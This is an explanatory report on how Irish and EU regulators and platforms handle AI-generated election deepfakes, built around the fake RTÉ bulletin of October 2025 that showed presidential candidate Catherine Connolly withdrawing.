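# Coimisiún na Meán and AI-Generated Deepfakes in Irish Elections

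## Who can act against a deepfake in an Irish election?

Coimisiún na Meán is Ireland's regulator for radio, television and online platforms. It opened in March 2023, taking over the staff and functions of the Broadcasting Authority of Ireland. Since February 2024 it has supervised platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on how online platforms must handle illegal content and wider risks, including risks to elections. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube all have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so a large share of this work falls to Coimisiún na Meán.

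A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Three days before the Irish presidential election of 24 October 2025, a fake bulletin in the style of RTÉ, the public broadcaster, showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race.

Two other public bodies help deal with such material. The Electoral Commission (An Coimisiún Toghcháin), an independent body set up in February 2023, informs voters, keeps the register of political parties and reviews how each election ran. The other is the European Commission, the EU's executive. Neither body, nor Coimisiún na Meán, currently has a working power to order a platform to take down an election deepfake, so the platform decides whether to remove it. The public bodies can ask and warn, and two of them can punish a platform afterwards.

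### What the DSA requires of the largest platforms

The DSA's election duties apply to very large online platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires each to assess its systemic risks, meaning risks from the design, running or use of the service rather than the harm done by a single post. These risks include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". A platform has to consider, for instance, how people could use fake accounts or bots to spread a false story quickly.

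Article 35 then requires the platform to reduce the risks it has found through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. One listed measure is to mark deceptive generated or manipulated videos prominently so that users can tell them from real ones, although the marked videos stay online. A single unmarked deepfake does not put a platform in breach, because the duty concerns how well its whole system handles such material. Platforms must submit their measures to the European Commission and undergo an independent audit.

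Only the European Commission can enforce these two articles against the largest platforms. In a July 2024 reply included in the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission* (2024), the Irish government explained that Article 56 gives the Commission exclusive powers over the extra duties of the largest services. The DSA allows fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Jeremy Godfrey, executive chairperson of Coimisiún na Meán, told a committee of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, in March 2024 that any enforcement would come after the elections, but that the prospect of it should push platforms to act faster beforehand (Oireachtas, *European Elections 2024, Voting Rights and Combating Disinformation*, 2024).

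The European Commission published guidelines on these election duties on 26 April 2024. They are not binding. A platform that departs from them must, however, be able to show that its own measures work equally well, as Technology Ireland (2024), the technology-industry group within the business lobby Ibec, acknowledged in a submission to Brussels. Godfrey had gone through the draft for the committee a month earlier. It recommended that platforms:

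- set up a team before each election that includes people who know the country;
- point users to official information, which in Ireland comes from the Electoral Commission;
- work with fact-checkers, label what they find to be false, and stop it from earning money or spreading through recommendations;
- have rules against impersonating candidates, and enforce them;
- make deepfakes distinguishable, and monitor the election information that AI tools give out;
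- review afterwards how well the measures worked.

His colleague Anne Marie Pollock added that the draft called for a rapid response arrangement during the campaign, involving senior managers and staff across time zones. For a fake video of a candidate, the rule on impersonation is probably the most useful item on the list, because a platform can remove a post within minutes if it breaks the platform's own rules, without first working out whether the post is illegal in Ireland.

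### Why Coimisiún na Meán cannot order a post down

Coimisiún na Meán is Ireland's Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises the DSA. It helps the European Commission with the election-risk duties. It also has its own powers to enforce the rest of the DSA against platforms with their main establishment in Ireland, unless the Commission has already opened proceedings over the same infringement. The most important of these other duties is in Article 16, which requires every hosting service to give people a way to report content they think is illegal and to handle the reports in a timely and diligent way. Services must also apply their own rules consistently. Snapchat has its EU base in the Netherlands and Telegram has its EU base in Belgium, so the authorities there enforce these duties for those two platforms.

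All of this supervision concerns systems, and Godfrey told the Oireachtas committee that his organisation does not moderate content or settle disputes about whether a given item is illegal or false. "We are not a censor," he said. A committee member asked how a body can combat disinformation if it has no role in deciding what disinformation is, and what good a correction does after polling day. Godfrey replied that it was the platforms that needed to improve, that they now had legal obligations where they had once regulated themselves, and that regulators should keep out of legitimate political debate. He did not promise quick results. There is a case for this restraint, since a state regulator that ruled on individual political posts during a campaign would soon be accused of taking sides, but it leaves Coimisiún na Meán with no quick remedy to offer a candidate.

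The limit applies even when a post is clearly illegal. After people threatened the Taoiseach (the prime minister) and his family online, Coimisiún na Meán said in its *Statement on Online Threats* that it has no powers "to compel the immediate removal of illegal content". It met with Meta, contacted the police and the European Commission, and began assessing whether Meta had met its DSA obligations.

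### What Part 5 would add

Part 5 of the Electoral Reform Act 2022 would give the Electoral Commission the power that Coimisiún na Meán lacks, but no government has brought Part 5 into force. EU countries must notify the European Commission of draft rules for online services. A minister told the Oireachtas in 2023 that Ireland had first notified Part 5 on 30 May 2022. Ireland later withdrew that notification and submitted a new version on 3 July 2024, with amendments meant to fit the DSA. That draft, *Regulation of Electoral Process Information, Online Electoral Information and Manipulative or Inauthentic Behaviour* (2024), contains five kinds of notice or order.

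| Instrument | What a platform would have to do | When the Electoral Commission could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Take-down notice (section 153) | Remove the content by a deadline and post an official statement in its place | The content is electoral process disinformation, and the notice is necessary to protect the vote |
| Correction notice (section 154) | Show its users a statement from the Electoral Commission | As for a take-down notice |
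| Labelling order (section 155) | State that the Electoral Commission is investigating the content | As for a take-down notice, while it investigates further |
| Access-blocking order (section 156) | Take reasonable steps to disable access to a page or account | At least two items there have already drawn notices or orders in the same electoral period |
| Behaviour notice (section 157) | Warn users about bots, or take reasonable steps to stop manipulation | The notice is necessary to protect the vote |

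The Electoral Commission could delegate these decisions to its chief executive, which would save time in the last days of a campaign. Each decision would have to take account of freedom of expression and proportionality. Anyone directly affected would have five days to appeal to a panel of Electoral Commission members who had no part in the decision, and the order would normally remain in force in the meantime. Ignoring an order would be a crime punishable by up to five years in prison on conviction on indictment. The Electoral Commission could also ask the High Court to enforce the order.

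Which of these powers would apply to a deepfake depends on whether it counts as "electoral process disinformation". The draft defines this as false or misleading factual content about the holding of an election, such as who is standing or when the polls open, that someone spreads to deceive or for gain and that may seriously threaten the fairness of the vote. A deepfake announcing a candidate's withdrawal fits the definition, but a fake recording of a candidate insulting pensioners fits it badly, because it contains no claim about how the election works. The Electoral Commission would probably have to rely on section 157 against that recording. The draft's definition of manipulative behaviour covers tactics likely to spread deepfakes, but section 157 provides for "reasonable steps" against the behaviour, which is vaguer than an order to delete one file.

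Part 5 would also make it an offence to publish online a false statement that a candidate has withdrawn, with the aim of influencing the result. Section 151 of the Irish Statute Book's *Electoral Act, 1992* (1992) already makes it an offence to knowingly publish a false statement that a candidate for the Dáil, the lower house of parliament, has withdrawn or died. It punishes the publisher but gives nobody power over the platform.

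Coimisiún Toghcháin's *Annual Report 2025*, published in June 2026, confirms that the government had not commenced any of the electoral commission's formal powers over online interference and disinformation. There is no sign that this has changed since. In *Irish presidential election 2025*, published after the vote, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, called for Part 5 to be activated.

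### The dispute over EU law

Technology Ireland wrote the main industry comment on the 2024 draft. It argued that the DSA already harmonises the rules on disinformation across the EU, citing Recital 9, under which member states "should not adopt or maintain additional national requirements" on matters within the DSA's scope. It then went through the draft clause by clause. Section 148 would make platforms tell the Electoral Commission when they learn of disinformation on their services, whereas Article 18 of the DSA requires reports to national authorities only for suspected crimes that threaten life or safety. Nothing in the DSA makes a platform publish a regulator's statement. The group also objected to labels announcing an investigation, arguing that they would damage a user's reputation before anyone had reached a finding. The wording of section 155 supports this objection, because it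 requires the Electoral Commission to be satisfied that the content is disinformation and then to tell the public that it has not yet decided.

Two years earlier, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties had raised a different objection in a comment on the first notification, fearing for free expression. ICCL (2022) warned that removal would depend solely on the Electoral Commission's opinion, with criminal penalties for platforms that refused, and that the powers could cover "almost any reasonable expression of political opinion" during a campaign. The 2024 text partly addresses these concerns by limiting take-downs to facts about the electoral process.

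The most serious objection came from the European Commission. In October 2024 it wrote to Micheál Martin, then foreign minister, that parts of the law were incompatible with EU rules, and it reserved the right to start the steps that lead to a court case. The provisions it criticised included the duty to notify the Electoral Commission, according to The Journal's *Law empowering state to tackle election disinformation on ice* (2025).

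The government made its fullest defence before that letter, in July 2024, when the Irish authorities told the European Commission that the DSA leaves each country to define illegal content, and that Part 5 would make electoral process disinformation illegal by creating a criminal offence. They said Article 9 of the DSA already provides for national authorities to issue orders against illegal content, and that the Electoral Commission would join the Central Bank, the Medical Council and others that do so. It would have no role in supervising the DSA. Platforms would have no general duty to monitor what users post, and the public would still mainly report content to the platform. The authorities also offered to delete several clauses if the European Commission preferred. The Journal reported in 2025 that the government had apparently not yet answered the October letter. Officials were drafting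 an amending bill, which the housing department hoped to see enacted that year.

The government seems to have the stronger argument on take-down notices. Technology Ireland itself accepts that disinformation which is illegal under national law falls under the DSA's rules on illegal content. The duties to report disinformation and to publish official statements are harder to defend, because they add to what the DSA requires of platforms. A bill with little beyond take-down notices might have met less resistance.

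### The voluntary framework

Without Part 5, the Electoral Commission has relied on persuasion. On 24 April 2024, before that June's local and European elections, it published a framework on electoral information, political advertising and deceptive AI content (An Coimisiún Toghcháin, 2024). It then promised guidance for the general election, including on deepfakes, according to the Irish Examiner's *Electoral Commission to issue guidance on use of AI and deep-fakes*. The November 2024 edition of the framework dates from that campaign.

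The April edition asks platforms and search engines to provide tools against deceptive AI content and to label it clearly. It asks candidates not to "knowingly produce or disseminate" such content where it could mislead voters, as reported in The Journal's *Electoral commission warns candidates and platforms against pushing misinformation using AI*. The framework is voluntary, and the Electoral Commission cannot penalise anyone for ignoring it, which may explain why Technology Ireland welcomed it within a day. The European Commission may still act under Article 35 of the DSA against a platform that fails to label deepfakes.

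### One post, from upload to penalty

Suppose that two days before a general election, a video appears on a very large platform based in Dublin. It shows Aoife Brennan, a fictional Dáil candidate, telling her supporters that she has withdrawn, although she has not.

Anyone who sees the video can report it to the platform. A report from a trusted flagger, an organisation with official status under the DSA, would get priority. Coimisiún na Meán's *Guidelines for candidates on keeping safe online during elections* (2026) cover what Brennan herself can do about harmful or illegal content. The Electoral Commission can use the reporting channels that platforms have opened to it, as it did over the Connolly video. Selected organisations may also be able to use the Rapid Response System, a temporary and voluntary arrangement. EDMO Ireland, the Irish hub of a European network of disinformation researchers,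 credits the European Commission with facilitating it. Brennan can also go to the police, since whoever knowingly published the video has probably committed the offence in the 1992 Act.

The platform then decides whether to remove the video, label it or leave it up. If it does nothing, Brennan can complain to Coimisiún na Meán, which can ask whether the platform dealt properly with her report but cannot order the video's removal. A court could order it, and with Part 5 in force, the Electoral Commission could also order it and set a deadline.

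Penalties for the platform would come long after Brennan's constituents had voted, and probably not for this video alone. Coimisiún na Meán could act if the platform's reporting system had failed, for example by leaving reports of illegal content unanswered. The European Commission could act if the platform had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of election deepfakes.

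## What did Coimisiún na Meán do for the 2024 general election and before the 2025 vote?

Coimisiún na Meán cannot order a platform to remove a post, so it did most of its election work in advance. During 2024 it questioned platforms about their plans and advised candidates on how to report content. Ireland held local and European elections on 7 June that year and a general election on 29 November.

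### Meetings and rehearsals

The June elections were the first since Coimisiún na Meán became Digital Services Coordinator in February, as it noted a fortnight before polling day (Coimisiún na Meán, 2024). It was still hiring at the time. According to its *Annual Report 2024*, it grew from 79 staff to 209 over the year. It set up four teams to supervise platforms, three of them solely for the very large ones.

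The European Commission ran the main rehearsal in April, when it tested platforms, national coordinators and civil society groups on fictitious cases of election manipulation that drew on real attempts, according to its *Commission stress tests platforms' election readiness under the Digital Services Act* (2024). On 3 June, four days before Ireland voted, it let the coordinators question the platforms directly about their preparations, according to a law firm's newsletter, RPLT's *Digital Platforms and Markets Updates*.

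Coimisiún na Meán took part in several such roundtables and stress tests that year, according to its *Annual Activity Report Pursuant to art. 55 of the Digital Services Act*. It also helped edit an elections toolkit for coordinators across the EU and agreed to two European Commission requests for help with investigations, but did not say whether either concerned an election.

In Ireland, Coimisiún na Meán held two election roundtables with platforms, other regulators and civil society groups. One was on 13 November, sixteen days before the general election (EDMO Ireland, 2024). It was meant to assess how ready the country was for disinformation, foreign interference and cyber threats, and academics and government representatives were also invited. Coimisiún na Meán also had regular contact with the Electoral Commission, but the activity report covers this in one line, in a list of seven national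 bodies.

Both annual documents give the number of roundtables and the kinds of people who attended, but their accounts of the meetings don't include what any platform committed to do about a deepfake, or how fast. This makes it hard to judge how much the roundtables achieved.

### Complaints and the contact centre

The contact centre opened on 19 February 2024 and answered about 1,400 queries on broadcasting as well as online safety by the end of the year. It is open from 8am to 6pm, Monday to Friday, so it is closed on the last weekend of a campaign.

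Coimisiún na Meán also received 322 complaints under the DSA in 2024. People in Ireland made 68 of them, and coordinators in other EU countries passed on the rest. None led to a formal investigation that year.

By September 2024, one in three digital services complaints to Coimisiún na Meán concerned difficulty in reporting illegal content, according to SCL's *Coimisiún na Meán reviews online platforms' compliance with Digital Services Act* (2024). The regulator started a review and sent platforms 18 formal requests for information about their reporting tools and user contact points. It was still completing this stage when it wrote its activity report for the year. Candidates in the November election therefore depended on reporting tools that the regulator already had doubts about.

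Coimisiún na Meán gave nobody trusted flagger status in 2024, so Ireland had no trusted flaggers of its own. In November that year, Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that Coimisiún na Meán had certified the month before, began to take disputes about moderation decisions by Facebook, TikTok and YouTube.

### What the candidate packs advised

Coimisiún na Meán published its first information pack for candidates on 23 May 2024. It contained links to the reporting pages of eight services, including Facebook, X and TikTok. According to Lacourt's summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory, *Information Pack for election candidates* (2024), the pack advised candidates to report content to the platform, appeal if necessary, and complain to the regulator if the platform failed to follow these steps.

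For the general election, the police joined Coimisiún na Meán in producing an information pack for candidates. Coimisiún na Meán and An Garda Síochána published it on 8 November, three weeks before the vote (Coimisiún na Meán, *Download our election candidate Information Pack, produced with An Garda Síochána*). The pack named a liaison inspector for candidates in each Garda division and gave candidates a dedicated email address for raising concerns with the regulator, which promised to give these emails priority. RTÉ's *Online safety pack launched for Election 24 candidates* (2024) highlighted the email address.

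The joint pack treats illegal content and harmful content separately. To report a post as illegal, a candidate may need to supply:

- the exact web address;
- the reasons for thinking it illegal;
- a name and email address;
- a statement that the report is accurate and made in good faith.

A candidate can report a harmful but legal post for breaking the platform's own rules. The platform must give a timely decision with reasons. A candidate who disagrees has six months to appeal to the platform free of charge, and can contact Coimisiún na Meán if the platform does not reply or does not allow an appeal. Anyone who fears for their immediate safety should ring the police on 999 or 112.

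One of the pack's six scenarios concerns a deepfake, a manipulated photograph that shows the candidate at a public event they did not attend. Coimisiún na Meán advised that such an image should be clearly labelled, as the European Commission's guidelines recommend. It also advised candidates to report the image to the platform where they first saw it, and said this was the quickest remedy. Some platforms ban disinformation, which would include a deepfake.

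The pack's table of content that may be illegal covers threats, harassment, incitement to hatred, sexual images and terrorism, but omits the 1992 offence of falsely stating that a candidate has withdrawn. A candidate who relied on the table might have reported a deepfake announcing their withdrawal only as a breach of the platform's rules, without making the stronger argument that it was a crime.

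### The survey of candidates

Coimisiún na Meán later asked candidates about their experiences and published the results in *On the digital campaign trail* on 2 September 2025. It ran an anonymous online survey after each election, emailing every candidate it could find an address for and asking parties and support groups to pass on the invitation. It also carried out 44 interviews, 22 about each election.

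The survey asked about three kinds of behaviour: offensive, abusive or hateful conduct, violent or intimidating conduct, and impersonation of the candidate.

| | Local elections | General election |
|---|---|---|
| Survey dates | 12 September to 14 October 2024 | 18 February to 30 March 2025 |
| Responses | 226 of 2,170 candidates (10.4%) | 66 of 685 candidates (9.6%) |
| Met at least one of the three behaviours (share of those who used social media) | 48% | 59% |
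| Met impersonation (share of those who used social media) | 10% | 18% |
| Met false information meant to offend or damage their reputation (share of all respondents) | 21% | 21% |
| Reported at least one incident to a platform (share of those affected) | 42% | 31% |

The impersonation figures come from only about 20 local candidates and a dozen general election candidates. The study defined impersonation as pretending to be a specific candidate online, for example by opening an account in their name. This definition includes a lot of activity that doesn't require AI, and it doesn't fit a fake news report about a candidate well. Such a report would more naturally count as false information, which tied with hurtful or degrading comments as the most common form of abuse in both elections.

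The published percentages are probably too high, though the survey data are not enough to tell by how much. About nine in ten candidates did not answer, and according to the study, those with bad experiences may have been keener to take part. The 59 per cent represents fewer than 40 people. If none of the candidates who did not respond had met such behaviour, the true figure would be about 6 per cent for the general election and 5 per cent for the local elections. That assumption is extreme, and some bias may run the other way, since some local candidates had closed their campaign email accounts and could have missed the invitation.

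The difference between the two elections, 59 against 48 per cent, is also uncertain and could be due to chance. Even random samples of these sizes would have margins of error of about 12 percentage points either way for the general election and 7 for the local elections. Coimisiún na Meán's *Online experiences negatively affect election candidates, according to our research* (2025) did use the word "surveyed" with both figures.

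The survey also gives some idea of how well the packs' advice worked. Counting each platform separately, candidates described 14 cases in which a platform removed the content, 38 in which it replied that the content broke no rules, and 29 in which it did not reply. The researchers did not examine the posts, so it is unclear how many of the refusals were wrong. At least one looks indefensible. When a candidate with a Muslim name reported a comment reading "Kill them all", the platform replied that the comment did not violate its terms.

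Few candidates took their complaints beyond the platform. When local candidates listed the other steps they had taken, 7 per cent had reported to the police and 1 per cent had contacted Coimisiún na Meán. Many candidates doubted that reporting would achieve anything, and others had no time for it during a campaign. This is a serious weakness in a system that relies on candidates to report first, particularly when a deepfake appears in the last few days of a campaign.

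### AI-generated content in the 2024 campaigns

Coimisiún na Meán documented very little about deepfakes in the 2024 general election. Its annual report and DSA activity report describe its election work but mention no deepfakes of candidates, and the survey included questions about impersonation and false information but none about AI. The only deepfake described in its 2024 election material is the hypothetical photograph in the November pack.

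This is weak evidence that deepfakes were rare, because the survey did not ask about AI. It does suggest that deepfakes were not what troubled candidates most. In the interviews, candidates talked mainly about threats, racist and sexist abuse, and anonymous accounts that some suspected were bots. One described masked protesters shouting outside their home after somebody published disinformation about the candidate online. Nothing in the study's account suggests that AI was involved.

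### Preparing for October 2025

The study, published seven weeks before the presidential election, set out what Coimisiún na Meán would do before the vote. The regulator would tell platforms that they urgently needed to develop and enforce their rules, including those against impersonating candidates and using deceptive manipulated media. It planned to raise the survey's findings at a DSA roundtable with platforms, other regulators and civil society. It would also give candidates more guidance on platforms' rules and a clearer explanation of what it could not do, and provide separate information for journalists.

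Some of Coimisiún na Meán's other commitments had no election deadline. It said it would write an electoral integrity strategy, look into why so few candidates report abuse, and consider reviewing whether platforms comply with the DSA, possibly including Article 14, which covers how they apply their own terms. John Evans, its Digital Services Commissioner, said the regulator would take the findings to the European Commission and to its counterparts in other EU countries.

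Coimisiún na Meán has more direct authority over broadcasters, and it had already changed their rules for the end of a campaign. Since the 1997 presidential election, when television and radio were the main sources of news, its predecessor's guidelines had included a moratorium on election coverage just before and during voting. The moratorium gave voters time to reflect and kept late claims off the air when nobody could check them properly. Once people also got news online, a false story could keep spreading there while broadcasters paused their election coverage.

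Coimisiún na Meán began reviewing the moratorium in February 2024. It looked at silence periods in other countries, surveyed public attitudes with the polling company Ipsos B&A and held a public consultation. It then replaced the moratorium with a duty of additional care, which first applied at the general election. The guidelines for that campaign took effect on 11 November 2024, according to Learning Waves' *Coimisiún na Meán publishes updated guidelines for broadcast*.

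New guidelines for the presidential election came into force on 22 September 2025. RadioToday's *New guidelines issued for Irish broadcasters ahead of election* (2025) reports that from 7am on the day before polling until the polls close, usually at 10pm, broadcasters must take extreme care with any election information they have reason to believe is misleading. They may correct it on air if they judge that useful, and they may still cover candidates, issues and breaking news. They may not report opinion polls or exit polls, or speculate about the result, while people are voting. The guidelines also advise broadcasters to guard against disinformation, including AI-generated deepfakes, and require clear procedures for handling live contributions from social media.

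This rule allows RTÉ to expose a fake bulletin on air even on polling day, but it places no duty on the platform where the fake is spreading. For the presidential election, the period of additional care began at 7am on Thursday 23 October, two days after the fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly appeared.

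## What happened when a fake video showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing?

The fake bulletin appeared on Facebook late on Tuesday 21 October 2025, less than three days before polls opened at 7am on Friday. It came from an account called "RTÉ News AI" and copied the look of RTÉ's Nine O'Clock News. As the Irish Times described it, an AI version of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announces that Connolly has just confirmed her withdrawal at a campaign event. An AI version of Connolly then says "with great regret" that she is ending her campaign, and a voice from a fake crowd calls out, "No, Catherine." Finally, an imitation of Paul Cunningham, RTÉ's political correspondent, tells viewers that Friday's election is "now cancelled" and that Heather Humphreys, the Fine Gael candidate, will win automatically.

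None of this could have happened under the election rules, because the deadline for withdrawing had passed on 24 September. When the Fianna Fáil candidate, Jim Gavin, abandoned his campaign on 5 October, his name stayed on the ballot paper and the election went ahead. His exit probably still made the video more believable, since voters had seen one candidate drop out only sixteen days earlier.

### Why the video was dangerous

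Aidan O'Brien, a researcher at EDMO Ireland, thought the video was far better than any other deepfake of the campaign. In RTÉ's *Fresh AI concerns after quality of election deepfake*, he said that it mixed genuine and AI-generated footage and reproduced RTÉ's graphics and studio correctly. The voices pronounced the names properly, which is unusual in a deepfake, and he suspected that whoever made it knew Irish politics and media well.

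Barry Scannell, a lawyer on the government's AI advisory council, found the video convincing enough to check RTÉ's website and other news sites for the story. He learned that it was AI-generated only when he returned to the Facebook page. The Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* pointed out flaws, including unnatural mouth movements. The account's name was also a clue, but anyone who received a copy from a friend might never have seen it.

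The video's news format suited its claim that the election was off. Such a report gives supporters of every candidate a reason to stay at home, whereas an insulting fake has to change voters' opinion of the candidate. The video appeared on the night of the final television debate. RTÉ reported that it was circulating while Connolly was taking part, although *EDMO Ireland comments on AI-generated election disinformation* (Culloty, 2025) placed it after the debate. People who had watched her debate had good reason to doubt the video, but many others would have seen only the video.

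Art O'Leary, chief executive of the Electoral Commission, had expected something like this. He told the Irish Examiner, in *Disinformation, the electoral register, abuse of politicians*, that fakes tend to appear in the last few days before a vote, when there is little time to debunk them.

O'Connor and McGinley describe an earlier, cruder Irish case in *Presidential election faced online threats amid sustained attacks on democracy worldwide*. At 5pm on polling day in June 2024, an anonymous TikTok account posted an old clip of the justice minister, Helen McEntee, edited to suggest that Ireland would start offering citizenship by email that day. Two days later, someone went to a Garda station to report her for election fraud and cited the clip as evidence.

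### How long it stayed on Facebook

O'Leary said that a colleague spotted the video late on Tuesday and that they reported it to Meta before midnight through a priority channel, which lets selected bodies report content for faster review. Meta had suspended the account by the time he got up at 4am. According to the Irish Examiner's *Stopping deepfake videos from going viral is like 'whack-a-mole'*, he later told an Oireachtas committee that his staff had seen the video at 10.30pm, within minutes of its going online.

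Press reports differ from this account and from one another. They include The Irish Post's *Catherine Connolly targeted with fake AI video announcing end to campaign*, The Journal's *Connolly slams 'malicious' AI-generated deepfake claiming she dropped out of Presidential race* and an Irish Independent story quoted in Briefly's *Catherine Connolly files complaint to Electoral Commission over viral AI deepfake videos*.

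| Account | What led Meta to act | Time online | Facebook views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art O'Leary | The Electoral Commission's report, before midnight | Account suspended by 4am | No figure |
| The Irish Times | Contact from the Irish Independent | Almost 12 hours | Almost 30,000, with nearly 200 shares |
| The Irish Post | Not given | More than 12 hours | Nearly 200,000 for "these videos" |
| The Journal | Not given | Not given | More than 160,000 |
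| Irish Independent, quoted by Briefly | Contact from the Electoral Commission, after press reports | Several days, for a series of videos | More than 160,000 for the series |

The two timings cannot both be right for the same copy of the video. If it went up shortly before 10.30pm and stayed up for 12 hours, it came down at around 10am the next day, about six hours after O'Leary found the account suspended. If Meta had suspended the account by 4am and the video had been up for 12 hours, it was posted at about 4pm on Tuesday or earlier. The Electoral Commission would then have taken more than six hours to notice it.

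Later copies and a second account do not fully explain the difference, because The Irish Times gave its 12-hour figure for the video on the original Facebook account. O'Leary told the committee that the video remained online after Meta closed that account, according to The Irish Times' *AI likely to be used to organise and undermine next general election* (2025), and ISD found a second "RTE News AI" account on YouTube. Journalists may have counted the hours until they learned of the removal. None of these sources gives exact times for the upload and the suspension, and Meta could settle the question by publishing them.

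It's also unclear whose message Meta acted on. The Electoral Commission and the Irish Independent could both have contacted the company within a few hours, and each could believe that its own message prompted Meta to act.

The Irish Independent reported 160,000 views for several videos over several days. The Journal gave the same figure for the withdrawal video alone, probably by mistake. The best estimate for that video is about 30,000 views on Facebook, which excludes YouTube, X and private messages.

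The account's earlier record is more troubling than the disputed hours. ISD found that "RTE News AI" had posted at least two other videos since September containing disinformation about Connolly and the election. The Irish Post reported that fake videos of RTÉ journalists claiming more than half of all ballots had been spoilt stayed up for days. Meta told The Irish Times that it removed the account for breaking its rule against impersonating people, brands and organisations. That rule applied just as clearly to the earlier fake bulletins, so Meta could have closed the account before it posted the withdrawal video.

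### YouTube and X

The YouTube version was labelled as AI-generated, but the Facebook version was not. O'Brien and Culloty (2026) report in *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* that the YouTube account had apparently been active since early September and that the company terminated it swiftly after receiving a report. YouTube evidently did not think the label was enough, and cited its policy on content that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not. By Wednesday evening, it had confirmed to The Journal that the video was gone.

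X kept the video up. It told RTÉ that it was labelling the posts as "manipulated media" in line with its policies (*Meta removes AI videos spreading Áras election misinformation*). By then the video had been on X overnight and had tens of thousands of views, according to the Irish Examiner.

ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, sent six experts to assess the election. ODIHR's *Ireland, Presidential Election, 24 October 2025* (2026) confirms that Meta and Alphabet, which owns YouTube, removed the deepfakes flagged to them and that X labelled them. Article 35 of the DSA lists labelling as one possible measure, so X's choice was not obviously a breach. But the label was a poor remedy for this video, because a viewer who read "manipulated media" would learn that someone had altered the footage but not that the election was still going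 ahead on Friday.

### What the Electoral Commission and Coimisiún na Meán did

The Electoral Commission could ask platforms to act but had no power to compel them. In its Wednesday statement, it said it had asked platforms to review the videos urgently. Coimisiún Toghcháin's *Annual Report* (2026) more directly describes a request for removal.

Coimisiún na Meán said on the same day that it was aware of the video, had contacted Meta to understand what immediate measures the company had taken, and had reminded it of its DSA duties to protect elections. It did not ask Meta to take the video down. It did not say when it had contacted Meta, so the company may have suspended the account by then.

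Jeremy Godfrey, executive chairperson of Coimisiún na Meán, explained the regulator's role to the Oireachtas committee on artificial intelligence on 18 November 2025. "Our role is not to ask for it be taken down," he said, according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. The regulator's role was to find out whether the platforms had acted appropriately, which it was still evaluating four weeks after the video. It would send its evaluation of the election to the European Commission.

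Coimisiún na Meán's lack of legal power does not fully explain why it did not ask Meta to remove the video, since the Electoral Commission had no power over Meta either and asked anyway. A better justification is that Coimisiún na Meán has to help judge the platforms' performance afterwards, and it could not easily judge a removal it had requested itself. Leaving such requests to the Electoral Commission also avoids two public bodies sending the same platform different requests, but it depends on the Electoral Commission noticing the video in time and having a working channel to the platform.

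At the same hearing, Naoise Ó Cearúil, a Fianna Fáil member of the Dáil, asked O'Leary whether greater powers would have let his office get ahead of the video. O'Leary did not think so, saying it was "hard to get ahead of" such videos when his office had no idea of their source. He compared the work to whack-a-mole. He was happy with the speed of the response and said the system had worked with Meta, but added that some other companies were less willing to help.

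His answer is convincing about prevention, since no legal power would have told his staff about the video before someone posted it, but it is less convincing about what happened next. He told the committee that he had "no investigative ability", and he did not know where the video had come from. X was also still showing it after Meta had removed it. A take-down notice under Part 5 could have been useful against X, had the law been in force, even if it made no difference to a platform that was already cooperating.

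O'Leary also told the committee that the video's impact had been successfully minimised. He called the video a warning for the next general election, due by November 2029, and that claim is easier to support.

### Connolly's complaint and the law

On Wednesday, Connolly called the video "a disgraceful attempt to mislead voters" and said she was "absolutely still a candidate". Her team reported it to the platforms and formally complained to the Electoral Commission, asking for the video to be removed and clearly labelled as fake. The team also wanted social media companies to preserve the metadata and help investigators identify whoever had made and spread the video. The Electoral Commission could pass on the removal request, but it had no investigators of its own to trace the video's maker.

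Suing would not have been much easier. Jane Bourke, an intellectual property lawyer, told Pinsent Masons' *Irish presidential deepfake row raises need for better persona protection rights* that the victim of a deepfake has to rely on a patchwork of rights:

- defamation, for harm to their reputation;
- privacy, for intrusion into their personal life;
- passing off, where the fake wrongly suggests that they endorse something;
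- copyright, which seldom helps because the victim rarely owns the original footage.

None of these legal grounds fits Connolly's case well. A false report that a candidate has stepped down is not clearly defamatory, and a speech at a campaign event is hardly private. The fake Connolly did not endorse a product or another candidate. RTÉ might have had a copyright claim over its graphics and any genuine footage, but Connolly probably did not. Even with a good claim, she would have needed someone to sue, and a judgment a year later would not have helped a candidate with two days left to campaign. An urgent court order might have been possible, but she would still have needed one of these grounds.

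Bourke proposed a personality right as a remedy, which would protect a person's voice, image and likeness regardless of who owned the original recording. She saw the Protection of Voice and Image Bill 2025 as a step towards this. Malcolm Byrne, who chairs the committee that questioned O'Leary and Godfrey, had introduced the bill earlier that year, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Connolly deepfake 'highlights gap in law'* (2025). Spearman's *Call to fast track Bill to criminalise AI deepfakes* reported that Byrne later urged the government to fast-track it after an outcry over nude images made with Grok, X's chatbot.

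A criminal offence could help a candidate, who could then report the post as illegal content under the DSA as well as a breach of the platform's rules. The offence alone would not remove the video.

### Did the video change any votes?

Connolly was well ahead before the video appeared. An Irish Times/Ipsos B&A poll published on 16 October had her on 38 per cent, Humphreys on 20 and Gavin on 5, with 18 per cent undecided. In the election, Connolly won 63.36 per cent of first preferences, against 29.46 per cent for Humphreys and 7.18 per cent for Gavin.

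Most of the rise from Connolly's 38 per cent in the poll to her 63 per cent in the result comes from how the two figures are calculated, rather than from a surge in support after the video. The poll's percentages include undecided people, while the result counts only valid votes. Among poll respondents who chose one of the three candidates, Connolly had about 60 per cent, Humphreys 32 and Gavin 8, which is close to the result.

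These numbers show no sign of damage, but they don't measure the video's effect. Nobody knows how Connolly would have done without it, and late gains elsewhere could have hidden a small loss. Turnout is more relevant because the video claimed that the election was cancelled. It was 45.8 per cent, 1.9 points higher than at the previous presidential election, but it might have been higher still without the video.

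The video almost certainly did not threaten Connolly's victory. She beat Humphreys by 489,156 votes, more than twice the highest count of Facebook views for all the account's videos combined. In a contest decided by a few thousand votes, 30,000 views would be far more worrying.

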